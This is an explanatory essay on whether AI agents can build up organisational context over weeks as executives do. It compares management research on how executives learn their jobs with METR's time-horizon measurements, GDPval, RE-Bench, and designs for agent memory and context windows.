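# Can AI agents gather context over weeks, as a human executive does?

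## What an executive knows and what an agent is given

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it search files, run programs, send messages and work step by step towards a goal that a person has set. Agents now do a fair amount of programming and office work, and researchers regularly compare them with human professionals. Those comparisons tend to leave out context, meaning what someone must know about a particular organisation, project or situation, beyond general skill, to do a task well. People in responsible jobs spend weeks or months acquiring context, and they keep it, use it, and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. An agent usually gets its context ready-made, in the instructions and documents its user supplies. Answering whether an agent could build up context over weeks, as a human executive does, requires looking at both the technology and what tests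 of it measure.

Suppose a company that makes laboratory equipment has to decide whether to close its line of small centrifuges. Sales have fallen for three years and the line loses money. The head of the division, six months into the job, has an hour to decide before the board papers go out. An agent gets the same question and a briefing file with the accounts, a market forecast, a list of customers, and a memo from the finance department recommending closure.

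The agent may well read the accounts faster and more carefully than she does, but she knows things that are not in the file. A hospital buyer told her over lunch that he chooses the company's far more profitable analysers because one service contract covers both machines. She knows that the finance director wants the factory floor for something else. In March she saw two distributors leave after a price rise that the forecasters had expected to be harmless. Someone who knew these things and saw that they mattered could add them to the file, but that person would then have done the executive's preparation for the agent.

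### How executives gather context

Management researchers call the process of learning a senior job "taking charge". In *How Newly Appointed Chief Information Officers (CIOs) Take Charge* (2013), Gerth and Peppard follow the management scholar John Gabarro in defining it as learning and acting until a manager has mastered an assignment and runs it as well as resources and constraints allow. They report that Gabarro's research from the 1980s suggests a new executive can need almost three years to get there. Their own interviews with 21 CIOs, the executives in charge of a company's computing, also suggest that the first 90 days, which many management books cover, are important but far from the whole process.

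Three years is the time it takes to gain both mastery and influence, not just to collect the facts, and part of it is spent winning trust. Gerth and Peppard describe newcomers working out what colleagues expect while also changing those expectations. Still, learning comes early. Burke and McKeen (1994), in *Facilitating the New Manager Transition*, list five phases of taking charge (taking hold, immersion, reshaping, consolidation and refinement), in which immersion in the business comes before reshaping it.

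The time is shorter by a less demanding standard. Michael Watkins, who wrote one of the best-known books on the first 90 days, estimates that midlevel managers take 6.2 months on average to contribute more than it cost to bring them in, according to HR Daily Advisor. The head of the centrifuge division is about to reach that point, but she is still far from meeting Gabarro's standard.

Executives spend most of this time talking to people. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School had the assistants of 27 chief executives log their bosses' time in 15-minute units, round the clock, for 13 weeks. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72 percent of that time in meetings, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings* (2018). They averaged 37 meetings a week, according to Associations Now's *CEOs Time Strapped, Not Always Time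 Savvy* (2018), and one reason Porter and Nohria give for these meetings is the need to "gather the information needed to make good decisions". Fortune's *CEOs Should Prioritize Time Management, Study Says* (2018) reports that face-to-face contact took up 61 percent of working hours.

At those rates, an executive who has been in post for 26 weeks has worked about 1,600 hours and attended about 960 meetings, which took nearly 1,200 of those hours. She spent only some of the meeting hours learning, since she also used them to give direction, win support and delegate. According to Bloomberg Opinion, the chief executives in the Harvard study spent 70 percent of their meeting time with subordinates, 3 percent with customers and 1 percent with suppliers. Most of what they heard therefore came from people inside the company who had their own reasons for telling it, and who could leave them misled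 even after months of meetings.

For his classic study *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), Henry Mintzberg followed the chief executives of five American organisations (a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system and two manufacturers) for a week each and recorded every contact and every piece of mail. The executives spent 44 of their 202 working hours at their desks and the other 158 (78 percent) on scheduled meetings, drop-in visits, telephone calls and walks around the building. About half of all activities lasted less than nine minutes, and a tenth lasted more than an hour. The executives skimmed 31 percent of their incoming mail, read 63 percent and studied 6 percent.

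Mintzberg explains his method through the morning of a composite manager, Mr M., and two moments show how context reaches him. At 8.40 an assistant warns him that people at a coming meeting believe a colleague was forced out and plan to make trouble about it. Later Mr M. walks past the medical centre on his way through the plant. Within the hour he phones the controller to say that the centre does not need its new wing because it is not using the space it has. The plan for the wing was presumably written down somewhere, but the unused space was not, and he noticed it on his way to do something else.

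Mintzberg's *Managerial Work* (1971) concludes that managers prefer to take in issues by word of mouth and that most of a manager's information "is never documented". This finding bears most directly on the agent with the briefing file, because a file can hold only what someone wrote down. It fits with an earlier diary study by Sune Carlson, which Mintzberg quotes. Carlson asked chief executives to record the purpose of each contact, and "getting informed" came up at least twice as often as any other.

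Five executives, observed for a week each, are a tiny sample, and 27 graduates of a Harvard workshop for new chief executives are not a random one. *Mintzberg was Right!*, a similarly small replication that followed four top managers for a week each, supported the original in all important respects. The individual percentages deserve little weight, but the broad pattern is more reliable because different researchers keep finding it. OpenStax's *What Do Managers Do?*, a textbook chapter, gives several more cases, including managers who did 58 activities a day at an average of nine minutes each, and others who worked for half an hour without interruption only nine times in four weeks.

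*Transition traps*, from the Swiss business school IMD, lists seven common mistakes new leaders make. The first is relying on reports and analysis instead of taking the time to meet and talk with new colleagues. An agent that knows a company only from a folder of reports starts in the same position, though not by choice.

Companies appear to value gathering context slowly, since most of them choose their next chief executive years ahead. *Learning during the Transition Period* (Elias, 2014) reports that more than three-quarters of successions are of this "relay" kind. The usual explanation is that the heir learns the business from the incumbent, but Elias found that hardly anyone had tested it. Earlier researchers assumed that the heir learned, or used the length of the apprenticeship as a proxy for learning, and some suspected that a long apprenticeship mainly teaches the heir to think like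 the incumbent. So there is good evidence that executives spend months gathering context, but much less on how much each extra month improves their decisions.

### How an agent holds information

A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training ends before the model is put to use, and conversations don't change the weights afterward, though the developer can by training the model further. A current model's weights encode a great deal about accounting, centrifuges, and how companies close product lines, but nothing about this company's distributors in March.

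Anything specific has to enter through the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure its size in tokens, which are word pieces. Several leading models can hold about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, 1,200 hours of meetings would come to more than 10 million words. The comparison is crude, because people forget most of what they hear and nobody needs a transcript of every meeting. Still, six months of an executive's working life would not fit into the window as raw text, even if someone had recorded it.

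The harness is the software around the model that controls what goes into the window. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls it a scaffold in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A typical harness works in a loop. It sends the model its instructions and the record of the work so far. The model answers with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open the customer list. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The record grows with every step, and on a long job it eventually approaches the limit of the window.

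Harness designers deal with that in several ways. Compaction replaces the long record with a summary, which the model usually writes itself, and anything the summary omits is gone from the window. A memory file holds notes that the agent writes for itself and reads back after its window has emptied. It is closer to an executive's notebook than to her memory, because the agent recovers only what it chose to write down and then rereads. Retrieval keeps documents in a searchable store outside the window and loads the passages that match a query. If the hospital buyer's remark were in a sales report about analysers, a search for "centrifuge" could easily miss it.

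All of these move text in and out of the context window without changing the model's weights. An executive is herself changed by learning how her company works, whereas an agent, in the ordinary set-up, "learns" it by adding text to a file. How well these methods can carry weeks of context is a separate question.

### What a time horizon measures

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. It is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a given rate, usually 50 percent. Because it is stated in hours, it is easy to confuse with the weeks and months above.

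METR estimates it as follows. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If *d* is the human duration of a task, *h* the horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, then

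P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log d))).

When *d* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. This is an average, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

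A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can also run for days and achieve nothing. The horizon does not carry over to every kind of intellectual work, since the tasks come mostly from software and all of them have clear goals that a program can check.

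METR times its tasks with professionals who, like the agent, start without knowing the project, to make the test fair to both. It therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to eight hours of work by a well-informed employee. Such an employee would probably finish the same task sooner.

METR's measure does reflect context that builds up during a task. METR treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. By design, the measure leaves out knowledge that someone gathered before the task began.

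### Where the clock starts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had proposed a more general yardstick of the same type in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He suggested treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outdoes the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* for a task.

| Time *t* | What the system must do better than most experts |
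|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia, recognise objects in images, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1 day | Write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Carry out medium-term plans such as founding a startup, supervise large projects, become proficient in a new field |
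| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo's time limits apply only to the humans. He did not limit how long the AI runs or how many copies of it work at once, because he thought the usual obstacle is being able to do a task at all. He judged that the systems of 2023 had reached the one-second level, were close to one minute, and were a couple of years away from one hour. He expected longer tasks to be harder partly because even people find it difficult to stay coherent over time, and partly because longer episodes are less like anything in a model's training.

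Several of his examples take more or less time depending on what the expert already knows. A doctor might need five minutes to diagnose a patient she has treated for ten years, but an hour for a stranger with the same complaint. A day sounds reasonable for negotiating a business deal if the negotiator already knows both companies, but optimistic if she has just met them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments on Ngo's post. He had once spent a month or two designing an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, if a colleague suggested a weaker laser, he could list the consequences within a second and start on ways round them, even though the question had never come up before. He argued that he could do this because he had spent the preceding month exploring and building concepts for a device with no close analogue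 on the internet. He suggested a stricter rule, under which the human starts the task knowing only what the internet records many times over. He also doubted that text in a context window can replace knowledge in the weights, and argued that no prompt, however long, would turn GPT-2 into its much more capable successor GPT-3.

Ngo replied that his framework already covered the case. If the task is to spend a month on new lidar research, he said, it calls for a 1-month AGI. If the task is to answer questions on exactly what one expert has been studying, the comparison is unfair because someone has picked the questions to suit the human. Byrnes objected that someone could ask an expert for a question that no AI could answer, and that choosing which areas to explore is itself an important human ability. Ngo countered that an AI could also pose questions that no human could answer in a second.

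Ngo's position seems reasonable for comparing general ability, but it is less useful to an employer, because an executive's job consists of answering questions on exactly the points he or she has been studying. Nobody chose the centrifuge question because an AI would do badly on it. On Ngo's reading, a fair comparison would give an agent the division for six months and then ask it to decide, which is a much bigger test than handing it a file.

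*t* conflates task time with preparation time. Task time is what the executive spends on the decision itself, here one hour. Preparation time is what she spent gathering context beforehand, here six months, though she was also doing many other things. Each can substitute for the other to some degree. Elias quotes Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who said of a senior colleague he had learned from that with such experience and feel for a business "you can make very rapid decisions". A consultant with no preparation might take three weeks to decide about the centrifuges, mostly spent finding out what the executive already knows. The same decision therefore takes an hour or three weeks depending on who makes it, and METR's convention in effect measures the consultant's time.

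An agent that beats other newcomers given an hour and the same file has shown real ability, but it might not beat the executive, so short comparisons can overstate a model's ability. Extra task time would close some of the gap. The consultant could ask about service contracts, if he thought to, but he could not observe the distributors leaving in March. He would have to rely on someone else's account, possibly the finance director's.

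## Why short comparisons can flatter models

The argument that short comparisons flatter models has four steps.

1. A short test puts everything the task requires into the prompt, so that it is fair to whoever takes it and easy to grade.
2. A person who takes it therefore gains nothing from context. Someone who has run a department for six months does no better than an equally skilled person who joined that morning.
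3. The model gives up much less. It had no such context to lose, and the broad knowledge it acquired in training still counts in full.
4. So the model's score, relative to the person's, is higher than it would be in a job where context matters.

METR deliberately leaves context out of its tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, illustrates what is lost with the example of a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs and find the faulty code quickly. She also knows her employer's priorities, so she can choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

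There is also some direct evidence that a model's general knowledge gives it an advantage in these tests. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75 percent of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. All of this counts toward the human time, which determines the task's official length. A model rarely has to look such things up, which METR gives as one reason agents finish faster than people.

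The conclusion also depends on what jobs are like. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, involve other people and change as the work goes on. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees a gap between benchmarks and real work in data from OpenAI and Google. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR is measuring the wrong thing. Most programmers know the code they work on, so a test of whether AI can do their jobs should use tasks that need context and people who have it. Reducing the context a task needs makes the comparison fair, but also makes the task less like a programmer's usual work.

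Such a test would be better, but it would take far more human labor. People spent 2,529 hours on the attempts METR used. Excluding tasks that take only seconds, there were 558 attempts, and a 40-hour week of preparation before each would have added more than 22,000 hours.

### Five issues from METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues ran one small experiment in which context mattered. They took five recent issues (requests to fix or improve something) from a code repository that METR's staff use. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six tasks. They recorded how long the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to do each task as part of their normal work. Outside contractors then tried some of the tasks, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried all of them.

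Maintainers marked the solutions as they would review a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if it could go into the repository as it stood and 0.75 if it had only trivial faults. It scored 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Best average score by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
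| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 16.2 | 76 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 93 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | none reported | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min (1.0), on a slight variant | 13.8 | 64 | 1.0 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none reported | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 18.6 | 88 | 0.02 |

METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. On the four tasks with times for both groups, maintainers took 35 minutes in total and contractors took 356, about ten times as long. The lowest ratio, for issue 8, understates the gap because the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes.

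Issue 8 illustrates the advantage of being an insider. Apart from its title, it consists of one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling data many times. A maintainer, who presumably knew what weights the rest of the analysis used and where they belonged in the code, needed 20 minutes. A contractor had to work out what change was needed.

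The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At the time, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. Maintainers took less time than that on five of the six tasks, so by their times o1 should have succeeded more than half the time on each of the five. It did well on two and scored zero on the other three. The contractors' times were all above 39 minutes, which would predict mixed results at best. Issue 11 was the easiest for the maintainers because it required only simple comments in ten files, but no agent completed it in about 30 runs.

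The contractors often didn't know the tools and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking data files), whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. Some of the contractors' delay therefore came from gaps in general knowledge that the models didn't share, so missing context can't explain the whole factor of 5 to 18. Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher who commented on the paper, adds that METR presumably selects its staff for being good at this kind of work.

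Context also helped people judge the solutions. Different maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91 percent, while different contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60 percent. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark a solution, and contractors took 8. An executive spends much of the day assessing other people's proposals, so this advantage may matter as much as the difference in working speed.

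### Converting newcomer hours into insider hours

The ratios give a rough conversion from newcomer hours to insider hours. If a newcomer takes *r* times as long as an insider, a task that takes a newcomer *n* hours takes an insider *n*/*r* hours. A 40-hour week of newcomer work would therefore take a maintainer 8 hours if *r* is 5, and about 2.2 hours if *r* is 18. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon would have an even chance of completing tasks that an insider finishes within a working day.

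These numbers are fragile because they come from one repository and a single contractor time for each task, and every ratio is for a job that a maintainer finished in 20 minutes or less. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones are far stronger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Models are still weaker where judgment matters, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

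A multiplier may also be the wrong way to describe the gap. The ratios in the table vary by more than a factor of three, but the extra minutes newcomers took vary much less, from 64 to 93. A newcomer who spent about 80 minutes getting oriented and then worked at the maintainer's pace would take roughly these times. If *c* is the orientation time and *m* is the maintainer's time, the ratio is 1 + *c*/*m*, which falls towards 1 as tasks get longer. Four tasks are too few to establish this, but they fit it at least as well as they fit a constant multiplier.

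Kwa and colleagues have a little more evidence that the newcomer's handicap shrinks as tasks get longer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Annotators estimated how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors who were new to the code try six of them. On the four estimated at under 15 minutes, the contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the estimate of 3.9. On the two estimated at between one and four hours, they averaged 131.6 minutes, about 10 percent more than the estimate of 120.

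The short-task figure is uncertain because METR had only a time range and used the geometric mean of its endpoints, apparently 1 and 15 minutes. If the typical fix takes 10 minutes, the handicap is about threefold. A few hours with the code is also much less preparation than a maintainer has. Even so, it makes sense that the handicap shrinks on longer projects. If an insider needs one month for a project and a newcomer needs two because he spends the first month learning, the newcomer takes only twice as long.

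| If a newcomer … | 40 newcomer hours equal |
|---|---|
| takes 18 times as long | 2.2 insider hours |
| takes 5 times as long | 8 insider hours |
| takes twice as long | 20 insider hours |
| needs 80 extra minutes, then keeps pace | 38.7 insider hours |

A week of programming seems more likely to fall between the last two rows than the first two. The bottom row probably overstates how well the newcomer would do, since a week's work draws on much more of a codebase than adding comments to ten files does.

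This does little to help the agent with the centrifuge question. The handicap is largest when a short task rests on long preparation, as when an executive spends six months gathering context and one hour deciding. On longer tasks the handicap shrinks because the newcomer has time to learn what the insider knows. A contractor can do that by reading the repository, but some of what the executive knows can no longer be found.

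Kwa and colleagues suggest that long horizons might eventually solve the problem on their own. New employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about a month, so an agent that could do a month's work might be able to acquire context as they do. That would follow if the month-long tasks involved learning how an organisation works. If the tasks were fully specified in advance, success would show persistence and skill but not the ability to find out what nobody had written down. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the paper's main authors acknowledges the related limit that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

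Even a large handicap would only delay forecast AI progress if it stayed constant. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, agents would make up a factor of 5 in about 16 months (2.3 doublings) and a factor of 18 in about 28 months (4.2 doublings). This assumes that agents get better at handling context as fast as they get better at everything else. If they improve at it more slowly, the delay could be much longer.

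### Tests that last hours

If people build up context as they work, they should pull ahead of agents when a test gives both more time. RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, seemed to show this on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour, or repairing a model with scrambled internal word representations. Agents scored higher than human experts when both had 2 hours, but people were narrowly ahead at 8 hours and further ahead at 32.

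The 32-hour result isn't evidence that people gain more from accumulated context, because nobody spent 32 hours on one problem. Kwa and colleagues, who reused the human results, explain that each person had a limit of eight hours. A human total of 32 hours must therefore combine separate attempts. The agents' time was split up too. According to Albanie, they scored best for a given amount of time when it was divided into several attempts and the best one was kept. More attempts give more chances of a good result, but each one starts with nothing learned from the others.

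The change between 2 and 8 hours is more informative, because each person spent the eight hours on a single attempt. People kept improving as they learned how the problem behaved, which means they were gathering context over the course of a day. The 2024 agents did better by starting again than by continuing, and Albanie attributes this to the models themselves rather than to missing information.

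Models soon caught up on tasks of this length. Kwa and colleagues counted an agent's run as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. By that standard, o1 succeeded in 7 percent of runs. Its successor, o3, succeeded in 40 percent when METR measured it in April 2025. The people could use AI tools, so their average score was higher than it would have been without them.

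In 2026 Anthropic reported a far bigger lead on a similar kind of work. Its model made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need 4 to 8 hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Nobody knows how long a person would need to reach 52 times, or whether anyone could, but the result suggests that a working day is no longer enough for people to overtake a model on this sort of problem. The problem also needs almost no context, because all the code is provided and the score is how fast it runs. An engineer with years at the company would probably have little advantage over an equally good new hire.

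### Prompts with less context

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn examples of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks took people about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared a model's product with the human one without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human product in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI also tested what happens when a model gets less context than usual.

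The people in this test had 14 years of experience on average, and the tasks came from their own work. The model still had an advantage, because these people wrote what it needed to know into the request, and several reviewers helped them improve the request. The score does not count the time already spent finding out what the task was. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out the context and decide what to do. They also left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people.

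The experiment used prompts rewritten to 42 percent of their original length on average. The short versions omitted details such as where in the reference files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format the product should have. GPT-5 did worse with the short prompts, and in particular it struggled to work out the context it needed.

In this experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues tested only GPT-5 and used an earlier version of the task set, so the results cannot be compared with their main figures. They also did not test people on the short prompts. Someone unfamiliar with the job would presumably have done worse with them too. But the model would be replacing the professional who normally does the work, and she already knows where the data are and what her client expects.

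The missing context was also quite easy to recover. An agent could find much of it in the files it already had, and none of it required weeks of watching how a company behaves. If GPT-5 did worse when this context was missing, it would probably have done worse still in a real organisation. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models may well do better.

Kwa and colleagues also scored METR's tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task came from real life or used up a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered an agent's success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict.

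Messiness is broader than missing context, and the researchers say they chose the factors partly because they expected them to be hard for models. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but on tasks of less than an hour, their success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier tasks.

### Choices that count against the models

Factors other than context also affect METR's human times, and some make models look worse than they are. People made about 460 attempts at METR's main task set, but METR averages only the 286 that succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR discards the attempt. This makes the task look shorter than it is, and so shortens the measured horizon of any model that can do it. Kwa and colleagues think the effect is strongest on long tasks, where often fewer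 than half of the human attempts succeed.

Kwa and colleagues left out the contractors' failures because many had little to do with how hard the task was. The pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on to something more profitable. When METR applied its own method to people it had paid to work for up to eight hours, it got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues regard as artificially low.

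Using an ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make the times about 25 percent longer, according to an estimate in the January 2026 note. The note also says that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, which would make the times shorter. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

According to the January note, different conventions could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. That is small compared with a factor of 5, but larger than the 10 percent handicap on the two longer SWE-bench tasks. So on METR's longer tasks the two errors could roughly cancel out, and it isn't clear that the published horizons are too high even by an insider's standard. But METR picked those tasks because they need little context. Better timing would measure more accurately how models compare with newcomers on such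 tasks, but would still provide little evidence about jobs that depend on what someone has learned over months.

### Whether more context would change the decision

All this context may also be less useful than it seems. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra information may add little to strategy in chaotic settings, where small unknowns grow until long-range forecasts become unreliable. They were questioning how far AI systems could outdo human leaders at long-term planning, but the same reasoning applies to executives. If six months of context barely improve a strategic decision, a test that leaves the context out does not distort the comparison much.

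This argument is somewhat persuasive for plans that reach many years ahead. It is also hard to refute with data, because Elias found little evidence on how a long apprenticeship affects a new chief executive's decisions. But much of what an executive knows is about the present rather than the future. For example, the hospital buyer's reason for choosing the company's analysers is directly relevant to what closing the centrifuge line would cost.

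Small differences don't always fade over time. Companies accumulate money, equipment and expertise, so an early decision that turns out well can leave them with more to work with for years. Where the future is unpredictable, the model with the briefing file and the executive are both guessing, so the gap between them would be small.

### Context that agents could have but don't

Albanie's main objection is that the tests also withhold context from the models, which he says will be easy to fix. He takes the repository experiment to show that knowing a codebase makes people about ten times faster. Models can read much faster than people, but the usual harness gives an agent very little of what a new employee sees. He lists chat threads, emails, plans and priorities, conversation transcripts, records of earlier work on the same computer and discussions of related problems. He calls this unused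 material a "context overhang".

He thinks companies have withheld this context from agents mainly because it is in formats meant for people and because sharing it creates security risks. He expects companies to overcome both obstacles because of the economic benefits. Agents would then gain most of what people gain from onboarding, and possibly more, since an agent could know a hundred relevant repositories, ten thousand emails and a hundred thousand chat threads in detail. Such an agent would also not have to settle for a second-best tool, as people often do to avoid learning a new one. If he is right, tests that leave out context underestimate how well agents could do on tasks that need it. He predicted a sharp rise in time horizons, followed by smoother growth as the most useful material ran out.

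Time horizons did then rise faster than the long-run trend. According to the January 2026 note, they grew about sixfold in nine months, while the trend of doubling every seven months would have produced growth of about 2.4 times. This does not confirm Albanie's explanation, because METR's tasks were still self-contained, and agents got better at them without access to a company's emails or chat threads.

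His argument is more convincing for software than for management. Programmers leave a detailed written record of their work, and a company could open most of it to an agent. Mintzberg concluded that most of a manager's information never gets written down. Companies could record far more of their meetings, but the lunch with the hospital buyer would probably go unrecorded, and people might speak less freely if it were recorded.

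Agents don't always use the information they have access to. In one METR task, agents had instructions pointing them to a local file that explained how to use an interface, but they typically guessed first and opened the file only after getting an error. METR also examined 32 failed runs by o1 and found that half ended because the agent gave up too early, often before looking at all the code or information it needed.

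Those models are now old, but GPT-5 had a similar difficulty in OpenAI's experiment, even though it was given the reference files. A company's archive would be thousands of times larger and would contain out-of-date plans and contradictory accounts of the same events. An agent would have to work out what information it lacked before it could search for it, without anyone telling it that the service contract mattered.

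## What gathering context over weeks would require

Noticing that something is missing is the first of six steps. To gather context as the head of the centrifuge division did, an agent would then have to get the missing fact, judge whether it was worth keeping, record it, recall it when it mattered and correct it when it changed. If the agent loses the fact at any step, doing the others well doesn't help.

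### One fact, from lunch to decision

Suppose the division's largest client, a hospital group, distrusts the firm that makes the centrifuge motors because a batch failed four years ago and ruined a week of blood samples. The two sides settled the matter by telephone. An agent takes over the division's purchasing in January. In April, the motor firm offers a large discount in return for a two-year contract.

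The purchasing records don't show how the client feels about motors. They may contain a trace of it, such as the hospital group always ordering an older model with another firm's motor, but the agent would have to find this odd and look for a reason. People expect a new executive to look for such things. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang writes that an experienced engineer starts a multi-year project at a new company by reading code and documents, asking questions, shadowing colleagues and doing small starter tasks. AI agents behave more like assistants, whose first duty is to follow the user's instructions. Most users would be surprised if a coding agent began by asking about the organisation's priorities for the half-year.

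The account manager who took the phone call knows the whole story, but the agent has to work out that she is the person to ask, and she has to be willing to answer. She might tell a colleague over coffee that the client thinks a supplier is careless, but not want to put it in a message to a program that stores everything. Other facts don't exist yet. As ezyang points out, an engineer can't experience releasing a feature until it has gone out, however long that takes.

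If the account manager answers in January, her reply may include a dozen other things about the client, and no decision about motors is pending. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents with very long histories, puts the difficulty formally. Let *C*(*H*) be the shortened version that an agent makes of a history *H*. Because shortening loses information, there can be two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, for which

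*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂).

A summary can reduce two different histories to "relations with the hospital group are good", even though the client distrusts the motor firm in only one of them. Nobody can then use the summary alone to answer a question that depends on that difference. The only sure protection is to know in advance which details will matter. Executives face the same problem, but a manager who has been through a supplier dispute has a fair idea which remarks to remember.

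The wording of the note matters too. "Client had motor problems" leaves out which firm made the motors, how strongly the client feels and whether the account manager knew this first-hand. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, observes that summaries lose specific values, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keep the broad pattern. Here the broad pattern is that the client is happy, but the agent needs the exception.

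The discount offer that arrives in April doesn't mention the hospital group, and the agent's note is in a file about clients. A search for the motor firm's name will find the note only if the note contains that name. The executive would probably think of the client as soon as she saw who sent the letter.

By then the fact may also have changed. If the motor firm opened a new factory in March and the client's engineers were impressed by it, an agent with a perfect record of January would turn down a good contract. To avoid that, the agent has to notice the change, which is the first step again, and then update every note and summary that repeats the old version.

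### Six weeks in tokens

Someone who listens to speech at 150 words a minute for six hours a day hears 54,000 words. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, count about 1.33 tokens per English word, so a day of talk comes to about 72,000 tokens. Six working weeks, or 30 days, come to about 2.2 million. A context window of one million tokens holds about 14 working days of talk if it holds nothing else, such as the agent's instructions or its own work. By the same count, *War and Peace* has about 753,000 tokens, equal to about ten and a half days of talk.

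Six hours a day is a cautious figure for an executive. The chief executives in Porter and Nohria's study spent about 45 hours a week in meetings. That would come to roughly 540,000 tokens a week and fill the window in less than two weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar estimate to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that reading a million words would take him days or weeks.

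Volume alone looks like a problem engineers can solve. Amodei says nothing prevents longer context windows from working, and developers need only train models on longer inputs and find the computer memory to run them. *MSA* (2026) describes an experimental design that reads from a store of 100 million tokens, or more than five years of working days at 72,000 tokens a day. Its score on a question-answering test fell by only 8.8 percent as the store grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. But each answer in that test is typically in a short passage, which makes the test easier than piecing together why a client keeps ordering an old model.

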